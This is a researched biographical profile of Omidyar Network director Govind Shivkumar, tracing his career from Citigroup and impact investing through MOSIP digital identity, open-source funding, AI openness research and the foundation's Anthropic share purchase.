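# Govind Shivkumar: career and work at Omidyar Network

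## Who is Govind Shivkumar, and what did he do before Omidyar Network?

Govind Shivkumar is a director at Omidyar Network, a US philanthropic organisation that makes grants and for-profit investments. According to his Omidyar Network staff profile, he oversees investments in late-stage AI and emerging technology companies and manages grants for open source, data governance and public interest AI.

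Before joining Omidyar Network, Shivkumar, a qualified accountant, worked at Citigroup, then at a small Bangalore firm that raised money for microfinance lenders, then at LGT, a banking group owned by the princely family of Liechtenstein, where he invested in companies with a social purpose. Most of the public information about him comes from staff profiles and conference biographies, which he or his employers probably supplied. But the trade press covered many of the deals they list, which gives independent dates for much of his career.

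### Omidyar Network

Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, and Pam Omidyar started Omidyar Network in 2004 and still fund it. It has committed more than $1.94 billion, according to its *Who We Are*. The organisation consists of two legal entities. One is a charitable foundation under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. The other is a limited liability company, which can buy shares in start-ups and fund nonprofits that are not public charities, such as 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organisations.

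Omidyar Network makes both grants and investments. A grant is money given for a purpose; the recipient does not repay it, and the giver gets no ownership in return. Some of Omidyar Network's grants cover a nonprofit's general running costs and others pay for a single project, but in both cases the recipient keeps control of its own programmes. An investment buys a claim on a business, usually shares. The investor makes a profit if the business does well and may lose the money if it fails. Investors often get some say in the business too, and Omidyar Network's staff sometimes sit on the boards of technology companies, where they help govern the company but do not manage it. *Mike Kubzansky*, a profile of an Omidyar Network executive published by Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights, lists about $650 million in direct venture investments, more than $1 billion in grants, and stakes in 24 investment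 funds.

Shivkumar spent most of his career before Omidyar Network in or close to impact investing, which means investing for a social benefit as well as a financial return. An impact investor might, for example, buy shares in a lender to low-fee schools, hoping that the shares will gain value and that the schools will improve.

His later work also involves open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect, change and reuse. The Linux operating system is a well-known example. Because nobody has to pay for a copy, its maintainers often have no income from sales, which is one reason philanthropists fund open-source software.

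### Education

Omidyar Network India's *Govind Shivkumar*, an earlier profile from his time at that affiliate, gives the fullest account of his education. He studied commerce as an undergraduate at the University of Mumbai and qualified as a chartered accountant, which in India requires both examinations and supervised practical training. He is also an alumnus of the Berkeley Executive Program in Management at the University of California, Berkeley's Haas School of Business.

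The Omidyar Network India profile names the executive programme, as does Project Liberty's *Govind Shivkumar*, a short conference biography, which adds that he "completed" it. Executive programmes are courses for people who already work in management, and they do not normally lead to a degree. Some of his other biographies, including longer ones, leave out the programme's name. His current staff profile describes him as an alumnus of UC Berkeley. Carnegie Endowment's *Govind Shivkumar*, from the think tank where he is a nonresident scholar, and OpenForum Europe's *Govind Shivkumar*, from a 2023 summit, describe him as an alumnus of Haas. A reader could take either wording to mean a Berkeley degree, perhaps an MBA, but none of these five biographies mentions one or gives the year of any of his qualifications.

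### Citigroup and Unitus Capital

Shivkumar began as an analyst in Citigroup's financial strategy group, according to OpenForum Europe. He advised clients across Asia-Pacific on mergers and acquisitions, financial strategy and capital structure (the mix of borrowing and shareholders' money that funds a company). Zonebourse's *Govind Shivkumar*, an entry in a French-language business directory, lists September 2008 as the end of this job but gives no start date.

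He then joined the newly founded Unitus Capital as an associate. Private Equity Info's *Unitus Capital* dates the firm's founding to July 2008. The firm arranges capital for microfinance institutions, which make small loans to poor people, and for other businesses that serve the poor. His biographies name two deals from his time there.

One was for Bandhan, a microfinance lender in Kolkata. In December 2009 Bandhan completed its first major sale of shares to an outside investor, the government-backed Small Industries Development Bank of India, which paid 500 million rupees (about $10.7 million) for a 10.92 percent stake. MicroCapital reported that Unitus Capital was the only financial adviser. Bandhan then had 2.1 million clients, and its main business was lending to poor women in eastern and north-eastern India.

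Shivkumar's biographies call this deal the "first institutional capital raise for Bandhan Bank", which is slightly anachronistic, since the bank launched in August 2015, according to IFC, the World Bank's investment arm. IFC also invested in Bandhan, but not until August 2011, according to its *Summary of Proposed Investment* (2011). *IFC invests $29.6m in MFI Bandhan Financial* (Davis, 2011) reported that this was Bandhan's second such investment. The first raise must therefore be the one of December 2009, which is the firmest date available for Shivkumar's time at Unitus.

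The other deal was much bigger. SKS Microfinance had almost 6 million clients, mostly poor women in villages, and in the summer of 2010 it became only the second pure microfinance institution in the world to list on a stock market, according to the World Bank's *Six Questions for Indian Microfinance Institution SKS*. The offer ran from 28 July to 2 August. It was worth about 16.3 billion rupees, according to Citigroup's *SKS Microfinance Track Record*, and investors applied for more than eleven times the shares available. The offer price valued the company at $1.5 billion.

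Unitus Capital's role in the SKS offering is less clear. At the time, Equitymaster listed Kotak, Citi and Credit Suisse as the lead managers, the banks that ran the sale. Unitus Equity Fund, a separate investment fund with roots in the Unitus charity, held SKS shares through a subsidiary and was selling some of them. NextBillion's *Not the Typical Charity Case* (2010) put the fund's expected return at about $70.4 million on the $6 million it had invested. Unitus Capital may have advised the fund or helped SKS prepare, but that is a guess. Omidyar Network India says only that Shivkumar "was part of" the offering.

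The directory also lists his Unitus job as ending in June 2010, the month before the SKS share offering opened. He could still have worked on the offering, because much of the work comes before the sale, and MicroCapital reported that SKS had already filed its plans with the Indian regulator that spring.

### LGT

Shivkumar next worked as an investment manager at LGT's impact investing business. Bridgespan's *LGT Venture Philanthropy* (2024) dates the organisation to 2007, and its money and methods came from the princely family's philanthropy. Reports of its Indian deals up to 2015 use the name LGT Venture Philanthropy, while later ones mostly use LGT Impact or LGT Impact Ventures. Shivkumar helped set investment strategy, looked for companies to back and handled deals from start to finish. Omidyar Network India lists four of those deals.

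Varthana, a Bangalore company, lends to low-cost private schools, which typically use the money to improve their quality. LGT invested at the beginning, in 2013, and again in the next round, which AVCJ, a trade journal for Asian private equity, dates to 2014. Omidyar Network led the 2014 round, according to its own announcement, so it and LGT were both shareholders in Varthana years before Shivkumar moved from LGT to Omidyar Network. LGT also joined two later rounds, the second reported in ImpactAlpha's *Varthana raises $55 million to finance affordable private schools in India*. It is not clear which of these rounds Shivkumar worked on.

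Sabka Dentist is a chain of dental clinics that very probably traded as MyDentist in 2015. LGT led an $8 million investment in MyDentist that June (Mann, 2015, *India's MyDentist raises $8m Series C round*). The company had been looking for the money since at least January (NextBillion, 2015, *MyDentist Raises Around $8M From LGT Group, Existing Investors*).

The third company, Aye Finance, lends to very small businesses, in amounts from 50,000 to 2.5 million rupees according to Business Standard's *AYE Finance raises Rs 70 cr in new round of funding*. LGT led its $10 million round in November 2016, according to Mann (2016) in *LGT leads $10m Series B for India's Aye Finance*.

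The last of the four is IMAX Program, which is unrelated to the cinema company. It sells schools a package of textbooks, lesson plans for tablets and worksheets tailored to each pupil's test results, and in early 2018 it served more than 800 schools and 300,000 students. IMAX Program (2018) announced on 16 February that it had closed a funding round whose investors included LGT Impact. EdSurge's *Dell Foundation Leads $13.5 Investment in Indian Edtech Startup* (2018) reported that the Michael & Susan Dell Foundation led the round, which was worth $13.5 million.

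LGT invested in all four companies, though there is a small doubt about the dental chain's name. The biographies are the only evidence of Shivkumar's own role in the deals. His name does not appear in the announcements for IMAX Program or Varthana's 2014 round, or in Bandhan's press release from his time at Unitus. That is normal, since companies tend to quote the head of an investing firm rather than the person who did the deal.

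### Was he at LGT for a decade?

His current staff profile mentions a "decade-long tenure" at LGT, which is hard to reconcile with the other dates. If he left Unitus in June 2010 and joined Omidyar Network India in May 2018, as the directory lists, he had seven years and eleven months between the two. The directory also shows a gap between two LGT jobs, from January 2015 to February 2016. Excluding that gap, he could have spent at most about six years and ten months at LGT. The directory also lists him as a consultant or adviser to Gray Matters Capital, an investment firm in Atlanta, until January 2016, but none of the five biographies mention this post.

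The directory is not a strong source. It still lists the second LGT job as current, alongside his posts at Omidyar Network, so nobody seems to have updated the entry. Some of its dates may also be imprecise. The first LGT job and the Gray Matters role both end on 1 January, which could be how the directory records a year without a month. The MyDentist investment of June 2015 falls inside the apparent gap, but if he left LGT later that year, he could have worked on it from beginning to end. He could also have worked on its early stages and left in January, or the gap may not be real.

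Still, a decade at LGT does not fit the timeline, even without the directory's date for his departure from Unitus. According to his own biographies, he worked on the Bandhan deal as a Unitus associate, and independent reports date that deal to December 2009. Ten years at LGT after that would have kept him there until the end of 2019, but the directory lists him at Omidyar Network India from May 2018. A decade at LGT that ended in May 2018 would have begun in May 2008, before Unitus Capital existed.

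The most likely explanation is that someone shortened an older biography and dropped an employer. In the Carnegie Endowment version, he spent "over 10 years" investing in private equity and venture capital at LGT and Unitus combined. The directory has him leaving Citigroup in September 2008, and the nine years and eight months from then to May 2018 roughly match that figure. The 2023 summit biography also fits, since it lists more than fifteen years of investing across Unitus, LGT and Omidyar Network, which would put his start in about 2008.

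So the decade probably covers Unitus and LGT together, and he more likely spent six to eight years at LGT alone. It is unclear exactly how long he was there, what month he started, and whether he left for a time in 2015. A dated statement from LGT or Shivkumar would resolve all three questions.

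## When did he join Omidyar Network, and how did he move from digital identity to open-source software?

Shivkumar most likely joined Omidyar Network's Indian affiliate in May 2018, to invest in digital identity. By March 2021 he was on Omidyar Network's Responsible Technology team and speaking publicly about its open-source grants, and by that August he was a director.

### Joining date

The May 2018 date comes only from the Zonebourse directory. The other evidence is consistent with it, but would also fit almost any date between February 2018, when the last of the LGT deals in his biographies closed, and July 2020, when he signed an article as a principal at Omidyar Network.

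According to the directory, he joined the US organisation in June 2021. He had already changed teams by 3 March, when Omidyar Network's press release *Major philanthropies tackle inequality by strengthening how open source code is developed* (2021) described him as a principal on the Responsible Technology team. June may be when he formally changed employer, or when he became a director.

### MOSIP

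According to Omidyar Network India, his first job was to find, assess and manage investments in digital identity, the electronic records that let people prove who they are. The best documented of these investments is MOSIP (the Modular Open Source Identity Platform), free software that governments use to build national identity systems.

Aadhaar, the identity system that India launched in 2009, inspired MOSIP. It had enrolled 1.3 billion people by 2020. Other governments came to Delhi for help in building something similar, but Aadhaar was too tailored to India to copy. Nandan Nilekani, the Infosys co-founder who had driven Aadhaar, proposed an open-source platform that any country could adapt. The Economist gave this account in a December 2020 article. S. Rajagopalan, who leads MOSIP at its host university, the International Institute of Information Technology Bangalore, reprinted the article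 as *Covid-19 spurs national plans to give citizens digital identities*.

With MOSIP, a government records each resident's details, often including fingerprints, a face photograph or iris scans, and issues a credential. A benefits office, for example, can then check a claimant's identity. Each function is a separate module with standard connections to the others, so a government can change its supplier of fingerprint scanners without replacing everything else. Leaving the original supplier of a proprietary system may be very expensive for a government. This "vendor lock-in" was the main problem Omidyar Network hoped to solve, according to Omidyar Network India's *Why We Invested*.

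Countries usually begin with a free pilot, registering two or three thousand people over three to four months, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding MOSIP* (2026). MOSIP's code is free, but countries that go ahead must pay for equipment and for contractors to assemble the system. Ethiopia's programme has $350 million in World Bank funding, while MOSIP itself runs on an estimated $5 million to $7 million a year.

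Most of MOSIP's own money comes from donors. By September 2022, it had received about $18.8 million, including $4 million from Omidyar Network and $10 million from the Gates Foundation, according to Biometric Update's *MOSIP's growth examined as Asian digital identity schemes expand in reach, applications*, which relied on a profile in the Economic Times. The 2026 report gives a higher figure for initial funding, about $28 million. MOSIP now lists its supporters as the Gates Foundation, the Norwegian aid agency Norad, Pratiksha Trust and Tata Trusts, so Omidyar Network may have stopped giving.

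Estimates of how many countries use MOSIP vary because people count different things. According to Shivkumar's undated Carnegie Endowment biography, 14 countries are implementing it. *Journey Towards a Billion IDs*, a 2025 MOSIP presentation by Rajagopalan, Santhanam and Narayanan, counted 130 million IDs and 26 countries, some of which were still running pilots or had yet to begin one. Only 11 countries had adopted it at national scale by August 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Partnership formed to integrate MOSIP digital ID with health information platform*. By the end of that year, MOSIP reported 29 country partners and more than 161 million registered users.

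### His part in MOSIP

Carnegie Endowment credits Shivkumar with "a significant role in the founding of MOSIP". The project began in March 2018, two months before he joined Omidyar Network, if the directory's joining date is right. But Omidyar Network did not fund the project until late 2018, according to Shivkumar (2020), in *The Open-Source, Identity Platform MOSIP Hits a New Milestone*. The directory lists him at MOSIP from August 2018, so he may well have worked on the grant.

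CV Madhukar was the senior figure on Omidyar Network's side and led its digital identity work worldwide, according to the World Economic Forum's *CV Madhukar*. He explained to The Economist why Bangalore was the obvious base for the project. Shivkumar's 2020 article quotes Madhukar, then a managing director, at length. The Carnegie biography could still be right, since a managing director can lead a programme while a more junior colleague does much of the work on a particular grant, but no independent account describes what Shivkumar did.

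He also joined MOSIP's executive committee, which advises the university on the project's governance, finances and intellectual property. According to The Economist, governments that wanted to use MOSIP had to assure this committee that their intentions were benign and their policies sound. He is probably still a member, because MOSIP's undated *Governance* page lists him and names a chairperson and president who were both in office in 2026. However, his entry may be out of date, since it gives his team as Responsible Technology, which his current staff profile does not mention.

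### Digital public infrastructure

In August 2021 Shivkumar published two articles on digital public infrastructure, a broader subject than digital identity. The term means shared digital systems, such as identity, payments and data exchange, on which governments and companies build their services. *How to bring digital inclusion to the people who need it most*, which he wrote with O'Neil and Nordhaug, compared this infrastructure to roads. Its examples included India's identity system, Aadhaar, its payment system, UPI, and Estonia's data exchange, X-Road.

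They distinguished this infrastructure from digital public goods, which are open software, data, AI models, standards or content that meet set requirements for privacy and other good practice. MOSIP is a digital public good, and the identity system Morocco builds with it is part of Morocco's infrastructure. Another digital public good, the health information system DHIS2, began in South Africa after apartheid, and by 2021 health ministries in 73 low- and middle-income countries used it.

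The case for shared systems drew heavily on the pandemic. In ten days, Togo set up a programme that used digital payments and data to get emergency cash to its poorest people. Sri Lanka adapted its existing health platform to screen for COVID-19 and trace contacts within days of its first case. In *Growing demand for digital public infrastructure requires coordinated investment*, Shivkumar (2021) concluded that countries need such systems before a crisis, and that putting them in place will take coordinated international funding.

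Rockefeller Foundation figures support the same conclusion. Lanning reported in *Co-Develop Spearheads a Global Opportunity for DPI Adoption* that, among governments that launched cash transfers during the pandemic, those with some digital public infrastructure reached 51 percent of their populations, while those without it reached 16 percent. The infrastructure probably does not explain the whole gap, since governments that had already built such systems may also have had more money or better administrators.

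Shivkumar and his colleagues also warned that badly designed systems can be dangerous. After the Afghan government collapsed, people feared that the Taliban would use the government's databases against them. Shivkumar and his colleagues called for rules that protect privacy and hold governments to account, and for alternatives so that people who cannot or will not use a digital system keep their access to services. A year earlier, Shivkumar had similarly called on governments adopting MOSIP to have privacy laws in place before collecting any data, consult the public openly, and give people a way to seek redress.

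The Afghan case shows that laws offer little protection once a new government decides to ignore them. MOSIP's vetting has a similar weakness, because a committee can assess the government that applies but not a later one that inherits the database. Collecting less data, which is one of MOSIP's design principles, would be a more reliable safeguard. A Harvard white paper that Omidyar Network funded and Shivkumar summarised recommended building systems that people can revise later and consulting marginalised groups throughout. It also advised funders to set up ethics committees to oversee their own decisions.

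### From identity to open source

Shivkumar had already funded open-source software through MOSIP, but the purpose there was to build better identity systems. From 2021 he also worked on the health of open-source software in general. The March 2021 press release announced $1.3 million from Omidyar Network and four other funders for 13 research projects on how communities produce and maintain open-source code. Shivkumar called the work "critical to ensuring future technological innovation promotes liberty and well-being".

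In *It's in everyone's interest to sustain our open digital future* (2022), Omidyar Network dates its programme on secure open technology to about mid-2021, close to the directory's date for his move to the US organisation. He may have continued to work on identity. A biography for a Project Liberty summit describes his remit as a director as "digital identification, privacy, and security" and doesn't mention open source, but its author may only have updated the job title on an older text.

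The June 2022 article has no byline on Omidyar Network's site, but a research digest, The Living Library, credits it to Shivkumar and Alex Krasodomski-Jones. They wrote it to promote *The Open Road*, a report from the think tank Demos that Omidyar Network had funded. They argued that hospitals, banks and social media depend on open-source software, yet volunteers do most of the maintenance, usually with little money or recognition. They compared the maintainers to volunteer firefighters whom everyone relies on but nobody pays or equips. The public notices only when something goes badly wrong, as with Heartbleed in 2014 and later Log4Shell, two security flaws that exposed huge numbers of applications.

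Shivkumar and Krasodomski-Jones disagreed with the idea that important systems should run on closed software from companies that can afford to maintain it. They wrote that closed systems are also vulnerable to attack, and that outsiders can inspect open code and find flaws. That is true, but both flaws they cite were in open code, so it is not enough to allow inspection if nobody does it. Their proposals to support developers, pay for security audits, and help the nonprofits that maintain technical standards address this problem.

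He discussed the subject again in May 2023 on a podcast about digital public infrastructure. According to Fletcher Forum's *Open Source Communities in the DPI Ecosystem*, the conversation covered how open-source communities should govern themselves and stay solvent. His recommended reading included *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, *The Open Road* and *Avoiding the success trap*, a 2023 policy report on treating open-source software as infrastructure.

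### The open-source practice and his advisory posts

The Carnegie Endowment's biography of Shivkumar credits him with establishing Omidyar Network's open-source practice. The practice's grantees include the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, Code for Science and Society, the Open Technology Fund, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), whose name the biography gives in the wrong order. IST's grant was for a framework for securing open-source software, according to its *IST announces new support from Omidyar Network to develop a framework* (2023).

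He also helped found the Open Source Policy Network at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, according to the same biography. The network brings together people who write, maintain and depend on open-source software, and advises policymakers on keeping it secure and well maintained. The Atlantic Council's *The Open-Source Policy Network* lists two of its early publications. One was *Avoiding the success trap*, which was also on his podcast reading list. The other, from November 2022, covered how to use software bills of materials, which list the components in a piece of software.

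His post at Carnegie is in its technology and international affairs programme. He has advised the Global Cyber Alliance and managed Omidyar Network's relationships with the UN Economic Commission for Africa, the World Bank's identity programme and the Digital Public Goods Alliance. In 2023 he chaired a group on disinformation at the UN's Oslo Governance Centre, according to OpenForum Europe. His biographies list these posts mostly without dates, and he may have left some of them.

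### The four funds

His Omidyar Network staff profile says he "played a key role in establishing" four funds. Each pools money from several donors. Omidyar Network backed all four, but his part is clearer in some than in others.

Co-Develop is a nonprofit fund that helps countries adopt digital public infrastructure. It grew out of the online conference of 30 August 2021 that Shivkumar wrote about the next day, where participants called for such a fund. The Rockefeller Foundation, the Gates Foundation, Nilekani Philanthropies and Omidyar Network launched it in 2022, according to GovInsider's *DPI will usher in the next generation of digital economies*. Its goal is for 50 countries to put at least one part of the infrastructure in place within five years, according to Co-Develop's *Frequently Asked Questions*. None of these accounts gives the fund's total size. Madhukar left Omidyar Network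 to run Co-Develop. Carnegie's biography of Shivkumar lists a strategic advisory position there, but Co-Develop's *Meet our Team* does not list him among its staff or investment committee members.

The FOSS (free and open-source software) Sustainability Fund is closest to the argument of his 2022 article. The Open Technology Fund (2023), a US nonprofit that supports internet freedom, announced it in January 2023. Omidyar Network, GitHub, Okta and a Schmidt Futures group provided money. The fund pays for maintenance, security and day-to-day operations at established projects, which often struggle to raise money for anything but new features. The 2024 round offered up to four awards of $150,000 to $400,000 each, over about two years, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Open Technology Fund Now Accepting Applications for Its Free and Open Source*. Applicants' software had to be at least three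 years old.

The claim is weakest for the Digital Infrastructure Fund, which pays for research into how people build and maintain open-source software. According to the fund, the Ford and Sloan foundations created it in 2018 and Omidyar Network joined in 2020. Its second research round, in March 2021, was worth $1.3 million. Open Collective's *Aspiration (project disbursement)* lists contributions of $605,000 each from Ford and Sloan and $200,000 from Omidyar Network. By August 2023 the fund was seeking proposals as the Digital Infrastructure Insights Fund, with Schmidt Futures among its backers (Lynch, 2023, *Digital Infrastructure Insights Fund 2023 Request for Proposals*). Shivkumar may have helped with that relaunch, but he did not help establish the original fund unless he was involved before Omidyar Network joined.

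The Data Empowerment Fund gives people and communities more control over data about them. In March 2023, Omidyar Network announced the $1.3 million fund with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, offering grants of $50,000 to $200,000 (Omidyar Network, 2023). Sushant Kumar, another director on the Responsible Technology team, spoke for Omidyar Network at the time. Shivkumar spoke for it when the fund chose its first eight grantees from more than 800 applications, according to Omidyar Network's *Introducing the initiatives supported by the Data Empowerment Fund*. The grantees included Hush Line, an open-source platform for whistleblowers, and a project with the African Content Moderators Union to document working conditions at companies that outsource moderation to Kenya.

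## How did he come to work on AI and openness, and what is his role now?

Shivkumar's job shifted towards AI sometime between 2023 and mid-2024, while Omidyar Network was making generative AI one of its main concerns. His title is now Director, Programs, and he handles both for-profit AI investments and grants.

### When AI entered his biographies

His biographies are the best guide to when he began working on AI. In 2023 OpenForum Europe listed his fields as open-source software, technical standards, cybersecurity, digital public goods, internet governance and Web3, a loose name for online services that run on blockchains. The list did not include AI. Carnegie Endowment's undated biography lists the same fields plus generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. By about mid-2024 his Omidyar Network staff page opened with for-profit investments in AI and no longer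 mentioned Web3, security or standards. That text dates from spring 2024 at the earliest, because it mentions Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and Omidyar Network did not buy its Anthropic shares until then.

Biographies can be out of date, though, and Project Liberty still used the older description of his job for a summit in November 2024, which focused on identity and left out AI. The 2023 list may also have been out of date, in which case he started working on AI earlier than it suggests. The subject was not entirely new to him, since the 2021 article he wrote with O'Neil and Nordhaug counted open AI models as digital public goods, though only as one item in a definition.

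### Omidyar Network's $30 million for generative AI

Omidyar Network changed direction in the same period, and on 5 December 2023 it announced an initial $30 million for the responsible development of generative AI (Omidyar Network, 2023). The month before, Vice President Kamala Harris had said that ten foundations would commit more than $200 million to public interest AI, and Omidyar Network's money was the first to go out, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

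Part of the money was meant to involve more people in shaping AI. The Collective Intelligence Project, for instance, would run "alignment assemblies", where members of the public discuss how to govern the technology. Other grants addressed the market power of a few large companies. Economic Security Project Action would develop proposals for a "public option", publicly available AI that competes with commercial products. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, would tell lawmakers about workers' experiences of AI. Omidyar Network also planned to invest in venture capital funds whose companies use generative AI for purposes such as medical diagnosis and chip design.

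Axios reported that the programme put immediate harms ahead of existential risk, the danger that AI might destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Participants in focus groups commissioned by Omidyar Network had wanted it to deal first with problems such as racial bias, deepfakes and the protection of intellectual property. Focus groups are a good way to learn what worries people, but they can't show how likely a catastrophe is.

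The announcement does not mention Shivkumar, but it overlaps with his later portfolio, which includes a venture fund and one of the named grantees, Humane Intelligence. Rumman Chowdhury, the group's co-founder, said in the announcement that seed funding from Omidyar Network had already helped it design its exercises, so the first money must have arrived before December. If Shivkumar handled that grant from the start, he was working on AI in 2023.

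### The Columbia Convening

He was certainly involved in AI by the first half of 2024, when he co-wrote a paper on what openness means for AI. On 29 February, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 people from AI companies, nonprofit labs and civil society groups to discuss the question. The paper came out on 21 May, according to Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024).

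*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) has sixteen authors, including Shivkumar; Yann LeCun, then at Meta; Brian Behlendorf of the Linux Foundation; and Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. The paper does not list individual contributions, so no passage can count as Shivkumar's personal view.

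Its subject is foundation models, large AI models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses. The term "open source" suits ordinary software because a programmer who has the source code can work out why the program behaves as it does, change it and run the new version. A foundation model also has code, but its behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training on enormous datasets.

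It is hard to say which of these is the "source". It could be the dataset, since the weights come from it, or the weights, since someone adapting a model usually starts from them and never touches the original data. The distinction matters when something in the data turns out to be fraudulent or a person withdraws consent to its use. Deleting the item from the dataset does not change the finished model, and Basdevant and colleagues saw no simple way to remove it from the weights without retraining the whole system.

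Cost is another difference. Anyone with a laptop can modify many open-source programs, but adapting a large model to a new field may take a lot of expensive hardware. Free access to the weights may therefore do little to reduce the power of the richest laboratories.

### Openness, part by part

The paper describes the openness of each part of a model separately. A model consists of datasets, code and weights, all of which have smaller components, and a developer can choose how openly to release each component. The licence, documentation and safeguards can also differ between components.

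Opening different components has different benefits. Researchers with access to the training data can check it for bias and hate speech. With the exact test questions, they can check a developer's published scores, which may shift with changes as small as spacing or punctuation. Checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training, let them study how a model develops.

The risks also vary. In *Policy Readout*, a summary of the February discussions for policymakers, Tiwari (2024) warned that datasets may contain personal information and that people could maliciously alter weights. Publishing the details of a model's safeguards lets outsiders test them but also helps attackers get around them.

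The label "open" is not enough to describe an AI model. People have used it for both Pythia and Llama 2, released in 2023, but outsiders can learn far more about how Pythia was made. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released Pythia as a set of 16 models, with 154 checkpoints for each and tools to reconstruct the data exactly as the models received it in training. Meta's Llama 2 also had downloadable weights, but the Open Source Initiative objected that its licence was not open source.

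Basdevant and colleagues also distinguish a model from the system around it. A chatbot needs a user interface and may have a separate filter for harmful content. They think safety should be handled mainly at the level of the whole system, since a model on its own lacks information about who is using it and why. This approach works better for a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers than for downloadable weights, because someone who runs the model privately can leave out the filter. In November 2024, the same hosts organised a second convening on how to make AI safer while keeping the values of open source, according to *IGP and Mozilla Host Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety* (François, Bdeir and Péran, 2024).

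The paper deliberately sets no minimum standard for an open model. That probably made it easier for sixteen people from companies, nonprofits and funders to agree. But a government that wants lighter rules for open models still has to decide which parts a developer must release.

There was still no agreed definition of open source AI in 2026. The Open Source Initiative had planned to finish its own by October 2024, but *AI Openness* (2026), from the British industry body OpenUK, reported in July that this definition "did not gain support". People now more often speak of "open-weight" models, and the G7 governments are looking at what openness should mean. OpenUK thinks it is probably better to measure openness component by component. It has a stake in the argument, since it was Meta's partner for the launch of Llama 2, which critics accused Meta of passing off as open source.

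### His present post

As of June 2026, his staff page listed him as Director, Programs, and there is no sign that he changed jobs later that year. The chief executive is Michele Jawando, a lawyer and former Google executive. Omidyar Network (2026) announced her appointment on 11 March, and she was due to take over in April (Pollard, 2026, *A civil rights lawyer will lead the billionaire eBay founder's philanthropy*).

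The senior vice-presidents below her include Anamitra Deb, who is responsible for programmes and policy. Omidyar Network's *Our Team* also lists Chris Jurgens as a senior director of programmes, a more senior title than Shivkumar's. According to an Omidyar Network job notice, associates on the programmes and policy team research possible grants and investments and report to a director.

Half of Shivkumar's job is for-profit investment in funds and late-stage companies, which have usually raised money several times and have products on sale. The other half is grants for open source, data governance and public interest AI. He shares the investment work with others, and OECD.AI's profile of an associate, *Jerome Nicolai*, lists for-profit AI investments among Nicolai's duties too.

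The staff page also calls him a specialist in "blended capital funds", which normally combine charitable money with money from investors who expect a return. It lists four funds as examples of his work on "risk and philanthropic funds", but these seem mainly to give grants, so it is not clear which blended funds he has structured.

The investment half may change because Jawando's predecessor, Mike Kubzansky, left to build a new organisation that will invest in AI for the public good. In February 2026, ImpactAlpha's *Shaping the algorithm* described it as a spin-off from Omidyar Network, codenamed Project Alexandria. It is meant to back companies that work on AI infrastructure, safety and auditing, and to give investors a voice in Washington. It is unclear how the new organisation and Shivkumar's team will divide this work.

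### The AI portfolio

The staff page lists five recent "investments", without amounts: Anthropic, EleutherAI, Stanford HAI, the SkyDeck fund and Humane Intelligence. EleutherAI and Stanford HAI presumably received grants, because one is a nonprofit and the other is part of a university, so neither has shares to sell.

The grant to EleutherAI probably concerns data at least as much as models. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Omidyar Network* lists a plan to support both open training datasets, through groups such as EleutherAI, and new licences that would clarify how people may legally share data. The entry lists this work as "planning".

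Shivkumar's portfolio includes two organisations that disagree about how to judge openness: Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and EleutherAI. HAI studies AI and advises policymakers. In October 2023, it and another Stanford centre published an index that scored developers of foundation models on 100 measures of transparency. EleutherAI criticised this approach, arguing that scores can turn transparency into a goal when it should be a means to something else, such as accountability.

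Humane Intelligence tests AI systems. It is known for red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, and opens these exercises to people outside the industry. The SkyDeck fund is a venture capital fund linked to the start-up programme at the University of California, Berkeley. ImpactAlpha lists two more Omidyar Network investments, Collab Capital and "Groc", probably a misspelling of the chip company Groq, but does not say who made them.

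### The Anthropic shares

Anthropic is the only one of the five with a published price. In early 2024, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling nearly 30 million Anthropic shares. Omidyar Network put in $1.5 million, the Ford Foundation $5 million and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. Together they bought just under 250,000 shares.

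Omidyar Network (2024) announced the purchase of "just under 50,000 shares", in a sentence that could refer to all three foundations. The prices show that this number covers Omidyar Network's purchase alone. It spent $1.5 million, or about $30 a share for 50,000 shares. The price was also about $30 a share for the 250,000 shares bought for $7.5 million, and roughly the same across the whole FTX sale, which raised $884 million.

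Kubzansky, then chief executive, told ImpactAlpha that he first called a contact at Anthropic to ask whether it would like a shareholder who cared about its mission. He was too late for that funding round, but Anthropic later told him about the FTX shares. He then called Darren Walker, the Ford Foundation's president, and nearly a dozen other foundation heads. The Milken Institute's profile of Kubzansky also credits him with leading the group. ImpactAlpha's account does not mention Shivkumar, and Jawando's staff page lists Anthropic in the portfolio built under her guidance. Shivkumar may have analysed the deal or managed the shares afterwards, and either would explain why his own page includes them.

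Some foundations declined because they doubted that the purchase would do any good. Anthropic had raised $7.3 billion the year before, and they asked why it needed their money. Anthropic received none of the money, because the shares belonged to FTX, a bankrupt exchange, and the proceeds went to its estate. Any social benefit therefore had to come from the foundations' influence as shareholders.

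That influence was small. Their purchase was less than 1 percent of the FTX sale, while Amazon had paid $4 billion for its stake, and they had no special agreement with Anthropic about its social purpose. "We're under no illusions," Kubzansky said. He hoped for regular conversations with the company, and he mainly asked that workers have a say when their employers adopt AI. Omidyar Network also praised Anthropic's long-term benefit trust, a body that oversees some seats on its board, because it shields the company from direct pressure by investors, a group that includes Omidyar Network.

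The three investors worried about "impact washing", meaning that their names would give Anthropic an undeserved good reputation if it failed to live up to its stated values. Each said it would sell its shares in that case. Selling would protect the foundations' reputations, but a sale of that size would put hardly any financial pressure on Anthropic.

It would probably also be very profitable. The combined stake had risen about thirtyfold in value by spring 2026, according to ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI*, although that article puts the original purchase at $5 million, which was Ford's part alone. At that rate, Omidyar Network's $1.5 million would be worth about $45 million, if it has kept all its shares. In October Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market (Rao, 2026, *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit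 fund*), which would make it much easier for the foundations to sell.

### Backing open and closed models

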